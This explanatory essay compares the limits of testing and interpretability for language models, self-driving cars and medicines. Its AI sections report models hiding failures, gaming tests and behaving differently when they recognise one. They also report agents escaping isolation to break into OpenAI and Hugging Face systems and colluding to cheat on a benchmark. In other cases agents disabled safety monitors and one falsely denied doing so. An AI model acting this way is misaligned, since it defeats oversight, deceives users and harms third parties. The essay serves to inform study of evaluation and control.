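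Some trends in performance reverse as models get larger. In one test, a model reads a description of a bet, its odds and its outcome, and must say whether placing the bet was wise. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, apparently because they judged the bet by its outcome, but GPT-4 did very well. OpenAI described forecasting GPT-4's loss, and in the same report gave this reversal as an example of what it could not forecast.

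In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that AI is "grown more than designed". He calls the study of deep learning largely an experimental science, in which researchers try to make testable predictions but treat large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise them. He adds that the results get harder to interpret as models become more capable. Present methods also improve easily measured abilities faster than other abilities, so a developer's scores are least informative about some of the things people most want to know. Anthropic researchers wrote in 2021 that developers and users routinely find unknown abilities in a large model years after training (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

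### One answer, and the next situation

Developers usually cannot say why a model gave a particular answer either. Suppose a language model assesses a loan application for a bank and recommends refusal. An engineer can record every activation that led to the recommendation. Bau points out that looking at a handful of neurons can take a neuroscientist five years, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals within minutes. The hard part is interpreting them, which he divides into finding what information a network contains and finding what it uses that information for. The engineer might find that the activations encode the applicant's postcode, but the recommendation may not have depended on it.

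The bank could ask the model to explain its output, but the fluent answer might be no more reliable than the bird program's caption.

It is hardest to know how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. Pachocki writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation and seem unlikely to develop one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. He applies this to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. A model may pursue the goals people set for it and still lack stable principles to fall back on when instructions conflict or circumstances are strange.

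Companies mainly train for alignment in two ways, and Pachocki gives a weakness for each. They can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, which works well on average but depends on the situations covered in training. They can also build on the descriptions of good conduct in the pretraining text and add more. A model may then reason in a way that looks principled, but if the company then trains it hard on very difficult tasks, it can learn to distort that reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

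*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most modern alignment techniques work by changing the data a model learns from. The data shape the network's internal structure, which in turn helps determine how the network generalises. Developers therefore influence behaviour indirectly, and they understand neither step well. Pachocki concludes that being able to check whether alignment training worked is arguably more important at present than the training techniques.

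### How a developer examines a model

Before release, developers test both what a model can do, such as finding weaknesses in software, and what it tends to do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from late 2026, describes several ways to study those tendencies.

The simplest kind of test is a fixed set of tasks with written scoring criteria. Some of OpenAI's tasks check whether an agent gets around an explicit refusal of permission, hides an obstacle that stopped it finishing a job, or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. Because the tasks stay the same, OpenAI can compare one model with the next.

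OpenAI also watches models during training and while its own staff use them, using other software to flag suspicious behaviour. To compare models on realistic work, it takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has each model continue from the same point. If the conversation involves tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses.

It also uses AI agents as auditors. They use a lot of computing power to search for situations in which the model misbehaves, adjusting each attempt based on the last. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. This method has an advantage over a fixed list of tests because nobody has to think of each kind of misbehavior in advance.

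Much of this work relies on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that recent models write out before they answer. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the content of this reasoning in training, because doing so could teach a model to hide things. Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's primary bet for studying how models generalise, but says the company can rely on it less and less. In more complicated work, a model's reasoning blends with its messages to people and other agents, which the company does have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any down. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that the company did not intend this (Mills, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

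Outsiders check only part of the evidence. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers state that they worked solely from the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not redact anything, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Assessing Anthropic's account of its model is a much weaker check than running independent tests on the model.

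### Tests without an operating domain

Daedalean's engineers can list the conditions in which their camera has to work, but no such list exists for a general-purpose language model. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot test a model in every possible environment and treats the tests it does run as proxies for the rest.

More testing helps mostly with situations that resemble the tests. OpenAI's staff use agents mainly for research and programming, so a model that behaves well with them may behave differently in a hospital's billing office. Testing can also miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations would probably not appear in 10,000 tests, but it would occur daily in a service with tens of millions of conversations a day. The company might still miss it, because the monitoring software also has faults.

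EASA wants an aircraft to check in flight whether the inputs to a learned system still resemble the system's training data. A similar check on a chatbot would have to flag unusual requests, but people use chatbots partly because they can handle unusual requests.

### When a model recognises a test

An aircraft's thrust reverser control gives the same output on a test bench as on a runway if its inputs are the same. Language models pick up on small signs that a scenario is artificial, such as an implausible company name or a password left in plain view, and sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Developers worry that such a model will behave well only when it appears to be in a test.

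*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, describes a case from 2025. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found activation patterns associated with this suspicion, suppressed them and reran the tests. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, so at least part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test.

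OpenAI has found the opposite effect in some of its models, which reason a lot about how they will be scored, a habit it calls metagaming. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what a model takes the test to be about. A model that treats an obstacle as a puzzle, for example, may try to get past a barrier that it would leave alone in real work. Test scores can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is. They were still somewhat informative, since the models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in use.

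Developers respond by making tests more realistic, but newer models are better at spotting what is artificial, so a test that was realistic enough for one model may not be for the next. A model can recognize even a test based on a real conversation if a made-up tool response contains an inconsistency.

### Fresh evidence for each version

A new version of a language model may differ from the old one in every weight. Developers can reuse the tests, but the old results don't apply to the new version. OpenAI says that evidence which established confidence in one generation may no longer be enough for the next.

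OpenAI's releases in 2026 show that developers cannot assume a new model will be better aligned than the last. Pachocki wrote on 6 September that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month the company cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because internal tests had found more deception than in its predecessors, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. Testing revealed a problem that the company would not have expected from the previous model's improvement.

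### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test that did damage. It was measuring how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software, partly to decide what safeguards they would need. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls separating them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model running with fewer safeguards than models have when customers use them.

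The agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers to the test. They were supposed to be working separately, but had found a way to leave each other notes. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but carried on with the intrusions for days, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it.

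The incident caused international alarm, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The company could reconstruct much of what had happened, largely from the agents' written reasoning. It also found likely causes in their training. A training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced complex kinds of cheating, which became more common during the run. OpenAI believes the habit of leaving notes came from other exercises, in which agents were meant to cooperate.

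This explanation is useful but looser than the one investigators gave for MCAS. It identifies influences that made the behaviour more likely, and OpenAI says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed". Pachocki notes that the agents kept to one limit from their training, not trying to manipulate people into helping them, but ignored others. No one could have predicted which limits would hold.

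Part of the failure was organisational and had nothing to do with neural networks. An OpenAI team had seen some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July did not grasp their significance. The FAA had a similar problem with MCAS. Many of OpenAI's remedies, such as better isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, are also conventional, and engineers can put them in place without understanding the model any better.

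### Looking inside

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen, who does this work at Anthropic, compares it to biology. Researchers look for a part of the network that becomes active in certain circumstances, guess what it does, and turn it off to see whether the behaviour stops.

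His team found that models often settle on words well before they write them. In a 2025 experiment, a Claude model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented the word "rabbit", and it then ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is good evidence because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the result changed as they expected, but it explains only one feature of a few lines of verse.

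In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an American start-up, made a more ambitious claim. Researchers had long believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which would make individual neurons useless for explaining how a network works. A standard example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes how Cammarata reinterpreted it as a detector of pointed objects. The neuron also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

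He then returned to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he managed to interpret 1.7 per cent of them. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. He estimates about 90 per cent for Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, but there he counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately.

These numbers do not establish a rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent, because they come from different models and different ways of counting, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. The 2023 study measured how well a machine-written description predicted when a neuron would respond, which is a stricter test than whether the neuron has one main meaning. According to testingthewaters, Goodfire also found that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one kind of model raised the loss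 by only 2.9 per cent, so a researcher might be able to ignore most of them. It is unknown whether any of this holds for the leading companies' unpublished designs.

Nanda's more basic objection is that even if researchers can name what each neuron mostly responds to, they can't be sure their account is complete, because neurons act in combination. A neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role when another particular neuron is active. A list of 307,200 meanings would do little to explain how the network uses them.

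The philosopher David Chalmers also argues, as summarised in The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*, that finding an active concept does not reveal the system's attitude to it. If a model's activations represent both a racial group and the refusal of loans, a bank would need to know whether the model has learned that banks often turn such applicants down or is aiming to turn them down itself.

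Researchers can also find meaning where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for making thousands of comparisons showed brain activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability research has the same problem. Several popular methods can give plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing because their weights are still random. They want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives. The rabbit experiment does better on this kind of test than a label that merely sounds right.

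### Anthropic's change of aim

Anthropic's interpretability team used to hope to explain models completely, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026 the team announced that it had moved its focus to work likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that a full account of the mechanisms has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, so two leading groups have set aside the goal of a complete explanation, at least for now.

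They are still trying to look inside the models. Lindsey expects this to matter more as written reasoning reveals less, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team wants tools that detect problems directly in a model's activations, and it also investigates misbehaviour after it happens.

One promising approach gives up some detail to produce a readable result. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training Claude to turn its activations into ordinary text. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it from the compressed version, which here is a written description. Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools for translating activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary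 line of defence.

A monitor like this could be valuable without explaining the model, just as a smoke alarm is useful without explaining how a fire started. But an alarm's makers can light fires to test it, whereas the makers of an activation monitor have to find or create examples of the misbehaviour they want it to catch. If a future model misbehaves in a new way, they again depend on generalisation, this time by the monitor.

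### Agents that switched off their monitors

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the software that monitors for misbehaviour. Both cases happened during internal programming work, and both agents ran on models already available to the public.

In the first case, on 3 October, an employee had told an agent not to send messages while it searched the company's chat system. During a repair, the agent took that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new setting removed its monitor so that the program would match a reference version, then told the user it had not done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had read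 routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents starting software with the monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company said the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too eagerly, or a tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation", even though it had the weights of both models and a record of the agents' actions.

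It is now developing tests for whether its models have such a tendency. One useful test would be whether agents remove monitors more readily than other components that are equally in the way. If they do, eagerness to finish the job is not enough to explain it. The false denial already counts somewhat against the innocent explanation, because an agent that removed the monitor only to match the reference version had no obvious reason to hide it. However, the agent may simply have reported its work inaccurately, as language models often do.

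## Self-driving cars and how much testing can show

Driverless cars also depend on neural networks that nobody can fully explain, but their failures are much easier to count than a language model's. A driverless taxi does one job in a mapped area, and there is a record of how far it has driven and whom it has hurt. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs about 4,000 such cars in more than ten American cities, and its case for having them on the road rests largely on their record.

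Self-driving cars are only partly learned systems. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a typical design. Learned networks take in camera images, laser scans and radar, identify what is around the car, predict how it will move and propose a path. A separate checker can reject the proposal and hand over to a fallback system, which might simply stop the car safely. Engineers can write the checker and the fallback as ordinary software and trace them to requirements, but they cannot do this for the networks. They have to drive the car to find out how often the whole system fails.

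### How many trials it takes

Suppose a car has the same small chance, p, of a fatal crash in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below p, a tester needs a clean record so long that a car with a rate of p would produce one with probability 1 − C at most:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

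Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

n ≥ −ln(1 − C)/p

At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of p. Ruling out a rate of one in a hundred, for example, takes about 300 trials. The 95 per cent means that a car with a failure rate of p would pass the test no more than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the car's failure rate is below p.

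Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Confirming through testing that a design meets it would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same calculation to cars. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it, and no company then had a fleet that large.

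This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. After one death the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the distance rises to about 435 million miles. After two it becomes 6.3 and the distance rises to about 578 million. Showing that a car is modestly safer than human drivers takes much more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if its true death rate were 20 per cent lower than theirs, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

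Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testers can measure their rate much sooner. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate, although no real fleet would go long without an injury.

### Why aviation does not rely on testing

Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software that must almost never fail would take too long to test, however ingenious the method. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

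They then examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over its first six recorded faults. Even if that trend continued, reaching the rate aviation needs would mean removing 23 faults, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear, which is too long to test.

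The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers given the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same hard places. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program were run on a million inputs, and two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Testers could look for joint failures directly, but these also have to be extremely rare, and confirming that they are would again take an impractical number of tests.

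Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software reliability researchers in London, reached a parallel result in the same year when they examined how well a record without failures predicts future reliability. Someone who initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, should give it a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving the next s hours. After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is only one half. To be 95 per cent sure that the system will run for a given period without failing, one needs a failure-free record 19 times as long. Confidence in extremely low failure rates would have to come mostly from something other than testing.

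Car makers have an easier target because human drivers are much less safe than airliners. At 25 miles per hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times the rate that aviation rules allow for catastrophic failures. Waymo said in June 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would cover 275 million miles in 16 months. A large fleet can therefore produce the evidence that Kalra and Paddock thought out of reach, but only after the cars are in service, among people who have not agreed to be part of a test.

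### What knowledge of the design can save

The usual reply to these results is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues worked out how far prior evidence can reduce the need for testing.

Suppose that engineers are already 90 per cent sure (odds of 9 to 1) that their car will cause deaths at a hundredth of the human rate, and want to be 95 per cent sure (19 to 1). To be cautious, they assume that if they are wrong, the car is about as dangerous as a human driver, because a more dangerous car would be less likely to go as far without causing a death. Over 69 million miles, the car would have a 99 per cent chance of causing no deaths if they are right and a 47 per cent chance if they are wrong. Driving that far without a death is thus 2.1 times as likely if they are right, which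 raises their odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. They need 69 million miles instead of 275 million. If they had been only 10 per cent sure at first, they would need 476 million.

The reduction in testing is justified only if there are good grounds for the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a backup system simple enough for engineers to verify in the traditional way could provide them. People would then rely on their understanding of the specified part of the car to reduce the testing of the learned part.

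The calculations also assume that the outcome of each mile is independent of the others, which is not true. A sudden change in driving conditions may cause a car to make several mistakes in a row. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a long record without failures can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in a system if the assessor doubts independence and had too little confidence in the system to begin with. The assessor may come to suspect that successes tend to follow one another.

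### Waymo's figures

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
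| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's crash data come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The benchmark comes from police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and to have more crashes.

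They also raise the injury figure for human drivers, because about 32 per cent of crashes with injuries are not reported to the police. This adjustment helps Waymo, but without it the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower.

The figure for serious crashes is based on very few events. The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in three such crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 58. A fleet that averaged anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 in the long run could easily have had three, so the true reduction probably lies between 85 and 99 per cent. The same calculation for all injury crashes, of which there were more than 180, gives a narrower range of about 79 to 85 per cent. Neither range allows for errors in the benchmark.

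Only some of these results have been peer-reviewed. Waymo's researchers published comparisons with human drivers in a scientific journal at 7.1 million miles and again at 56.7 million. The first found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 2.8, a reduction of about 80 per cent. The figures for 271 million miles come from a company update that uses the same methods. Quartz described the research behind an earlier update as peer-reviewed, but the reviewers had assessed only the method and about the first quarter of the miles. Waymo publishes the data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

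### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 for all companies with highly automated cars. After removing duplicates, crashes on private land and incidents that were not crashes, they had 736. They read the description of each one and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police.

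Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 reportable crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent, which is close to the company's own estimate.

The results for individual cities differ more. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 per cent fewer crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The figures cover different years and kinds of crash. Waymo also weights its comparison towards busy districts, while IIHS compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area, which probably accounts for some of the gap too. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little by then, IIHS found 4 per cent more crashes.

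This check was independent of Waymo's analysts, but it relied on Waymo's own crash descriptions and on mileage figures that no law requires the company to publish. Other companies release few mileage figures or none, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an article in Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that had injured someone or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, another road user had run into the Waymo, most often from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40 per cent less often than they did human-driven cars, which suggests that the Waymos were not inviting these crashes by braking oddly.

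When the Waymos made mistakes, it was usually by being too cautious. In October 2025 one drove onto a freeway by mistake, could not continue, and stopped in a traffic lane near the Golden Gate Bridge. A car swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing seems to have touched the Waymo. If so, the crash would be missing from the company's comparison, which leaves out crashes in which the Waymo was not touched because police records do not list such vehicles. The rule applies equally to Waymos and human drivers, but it excludes one of the ways an overcautious car is most likely to do harm.

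### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo's cars drive on roads the company has mapped in advance, in cities with almost no snow. Its benchmark comes from the same cities, so the comparison is reasonably fair to human drivers there, but it does not show how the cars would do in a Minnesota winter. Waymo (2026) says its results have held up as its territory has changed, citing airport trips and Atlanta, where its cars drove 5.4 million miles with 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. Moving to a new kind of road has not always gone as smoothly. In May 2026 the company paused freeway trips in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction zones, according to *Data* (2026), an Arizona news report.

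A second difficulty is that the 271 million miles were not all driven by the same software. Waymo keeps changing it, and a retrained network may behave differently from earlier versions. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a first version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are 99 per cent sure that the next version is no worse, it needs to drive another 19 million. If they are only 80 per cent sure, it needs to drive about 170 million, more than the first version did, because the strong evidence about design applied only to the first version. The same calculation applies to a move to a new city.

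Waymo says that it assesses each software release before the public rides in cars that use it, and that it uses the crash record to check whether those assessments were right. This is a sensible answer, and years of steady results support it. But it means that passengers in a newly updated car are relying more on Waymo's process for approving software than on the car's own record.

Whether Waymos cause fewer deaths than human drivers is still unsettled. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths over 271 million miles. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports three fatal crashes involving Waymos: one in San Francisco in which several vehicles collided with an empty Waymo, one in Arizona in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit him, and one in Dallas in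 August 2026 that killed a pedestrian. The Dallas crash happened after the period that Waymo's figures cover. The company does not appear to have been at fault in any of the three.

The human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's test includes deaths in crashes that the driver did nothing to cause. Excluding such deaths from Waymo's count would mean excluding them from the human rate too, which would lower the benchmark and increase the required distance. Even if Waymo's cars have caused no deaths, then, it doesn't follow that they have nearly passed the test. If all deaths count, the two by the end of June would require 578 million miles, about twice what Waymo had driven. The national rate is also a crude benchmark, since it includes rural roads and freeways. A car with 95 per cent fewer serious crashes probably also kills fewer people, but this is an inference from injuries.

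People also disagree about which humans to compare the cars with. The benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say the results may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. In 2024, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re published an analysis of insurance claims covering 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. The cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in the newest cars, which often have such braking, and 92 per cent fewer than drivers in general. There is no comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers because no one records how many miles they drive.

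The definition of a crash can matter even more than the choice of driver. *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark*, from former Waymo competitor Cruise, put human ride-hail drivers at 64.9 crashes per million miles, using in-car instruments that detected even slight contact. That is 16 times the rate IIHS derived from police records. A company could make its cars look excellent by comparing its own police-reported crashes with a benchmark like this.

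Changes in which crashes must be reported can also create false trends. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall may be real, but in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report many of the most trivial incidents.

Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to totals of this kind altogether because they can hide unusual failures. Salako and Muhammad raise a similar concern mathematically. If the records show only that a checker failed four times in 50,000 decisions, an assessor cannot tell whether it braked four times for nothing or missed four pedestrians. Salako and Muhammad found that even assessors who try to be cautious with such records can end up dangerously optimistic.

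### Who trusts the cars

Most Americans do not share Waymo's confidence. The motoring organisation AAA found in early 2025 that 61 per cent of US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, while 13 per cent would trust one enough to ride in it, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. Waymo had published several years of favourable results by early 2025, but these had not persuaded most people, who may not have heard of them.

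In a 2025 study by the market research company J.D. Power, 76 per cent of people who had used a robotaxi were confident in the technology, against 20 per cent of those who had not. A smooth ride probably reassures people, but it is weak evidence of safety, because at Waymo's current crash rate a passenger could take hundreds of thousands of five-mile trips before being in a crash that hurt anyone. Part of the gap in confidence must also exist before the first ride, since frightened people are less likely to book one.

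The psychologists Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reported in 2021 that Americans wanted self-driving cars to be much safer than the average driver before they would use them. One reason was that most of them believed they drove better than average. A comparison with all drivers, including drunk ones, does little to help such people decide whether to let a car drive them.

Others object to the cars for reasons that a better safety record would not settle. Residents of Santa Monica have obstructed Waymos in a dispute over noisy charging stations, and San Diego's council has asked the state for a say in where robotaxis operate.

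### The Cruise crash

Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes responsible. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Arizona, while the car's human supervisor was looking at a phone. Investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements and so failed to predict her path. The share of US drivers who told AAA they were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in spring 2018.

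The second crash involved Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after such impacts, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

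Cruise's managers focused on correcting early news reports that blamed their car for the whole accident. The day after the crash, they met officials and played a video of it, but did not mention the dragging. Connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing that part of the video, and California's regulator later said Cruise had not shown it that footage. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, according to lawyers the company hired to investigate. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive officials. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

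The fault in the car was easier to fix. Within weeks Cruise had identified it and recalled 950 vehicles for a software update that would keep them still after a similar collision. But California had already suspended the company's permits on 24 October, saying that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. The chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. As with the 737 MAX, regulators lost confidence in the company at least as much because of its conduct as because of its software. Cruise's conduct also exposed a weakness in judging learned systems by their record, since outsiders usually depend on the company to report it.

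The crash's effect on public opinion is harder to find. AAA found that 68 per cent of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars in early 2023, before the crash, and 66 per cent in early 2024. In San Francisco, where the crash happened, opinion moved in the cars' favour. GrowSF, a local political group that supports robotaxis, found that 44 per cent of voters approved of them in September 2023 and 67 per cent in July 2025. By then Cruise's cars were no longer on the city's streets, and Waymo's had become common.

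## Medicines that work for reasons not fully known

Waymo asks people to judge its cars mainly by their results, and regulators have judged medicines that way for decades. A company can sell a drug that nobody can fully explain, provided trials show that it works and is safe enough. Defenders of opaque AI often point this out. In *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, Scherer (2017) argued that not knowing how a learned system works is no reason to ban it, since doctors prescribe many drugs they barely understand, and proposed managing the risk with more testing.

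### Anaesthetics, lithium and paracetamol

The dentist William Morton demonstrated ether anaesthesia in Boston in 1846. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton each noticed that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. This suggested that anaesthetics work by disturbing the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But the pattern is only approximate, as *Inhaled Anesthetics* explains, and some oil-soluble substances do not cause anaesthesia.

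Pharmacologists now think most anaesthetics act on proteins. Propofol, the most widely used, strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical that quietens nerve cells. In 2003 researchers changed a single amino acid in one type of GABA receptor in mice, and propofol no longer stopped the mice from pulling back a pinched paw.

It is much less clear how these effects on cells remove consciousness. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026) describes experiments in which different drugs made people unresponsive through different changes in the brain. Under propofol, local groups of neurons keep firing but lose their coordination. Under ketamine, more complex activity continues, and some volunteers who had seemed unconscious later described vivid experiences. In a 2017 study, researchers used a tight cuff to keep muscle relaxant out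 of one forearm, then asked 260 anaesthetised patients to squeeze a hand. Twelve did, and none of the patients questioned afterwards remembered anything from the operation.

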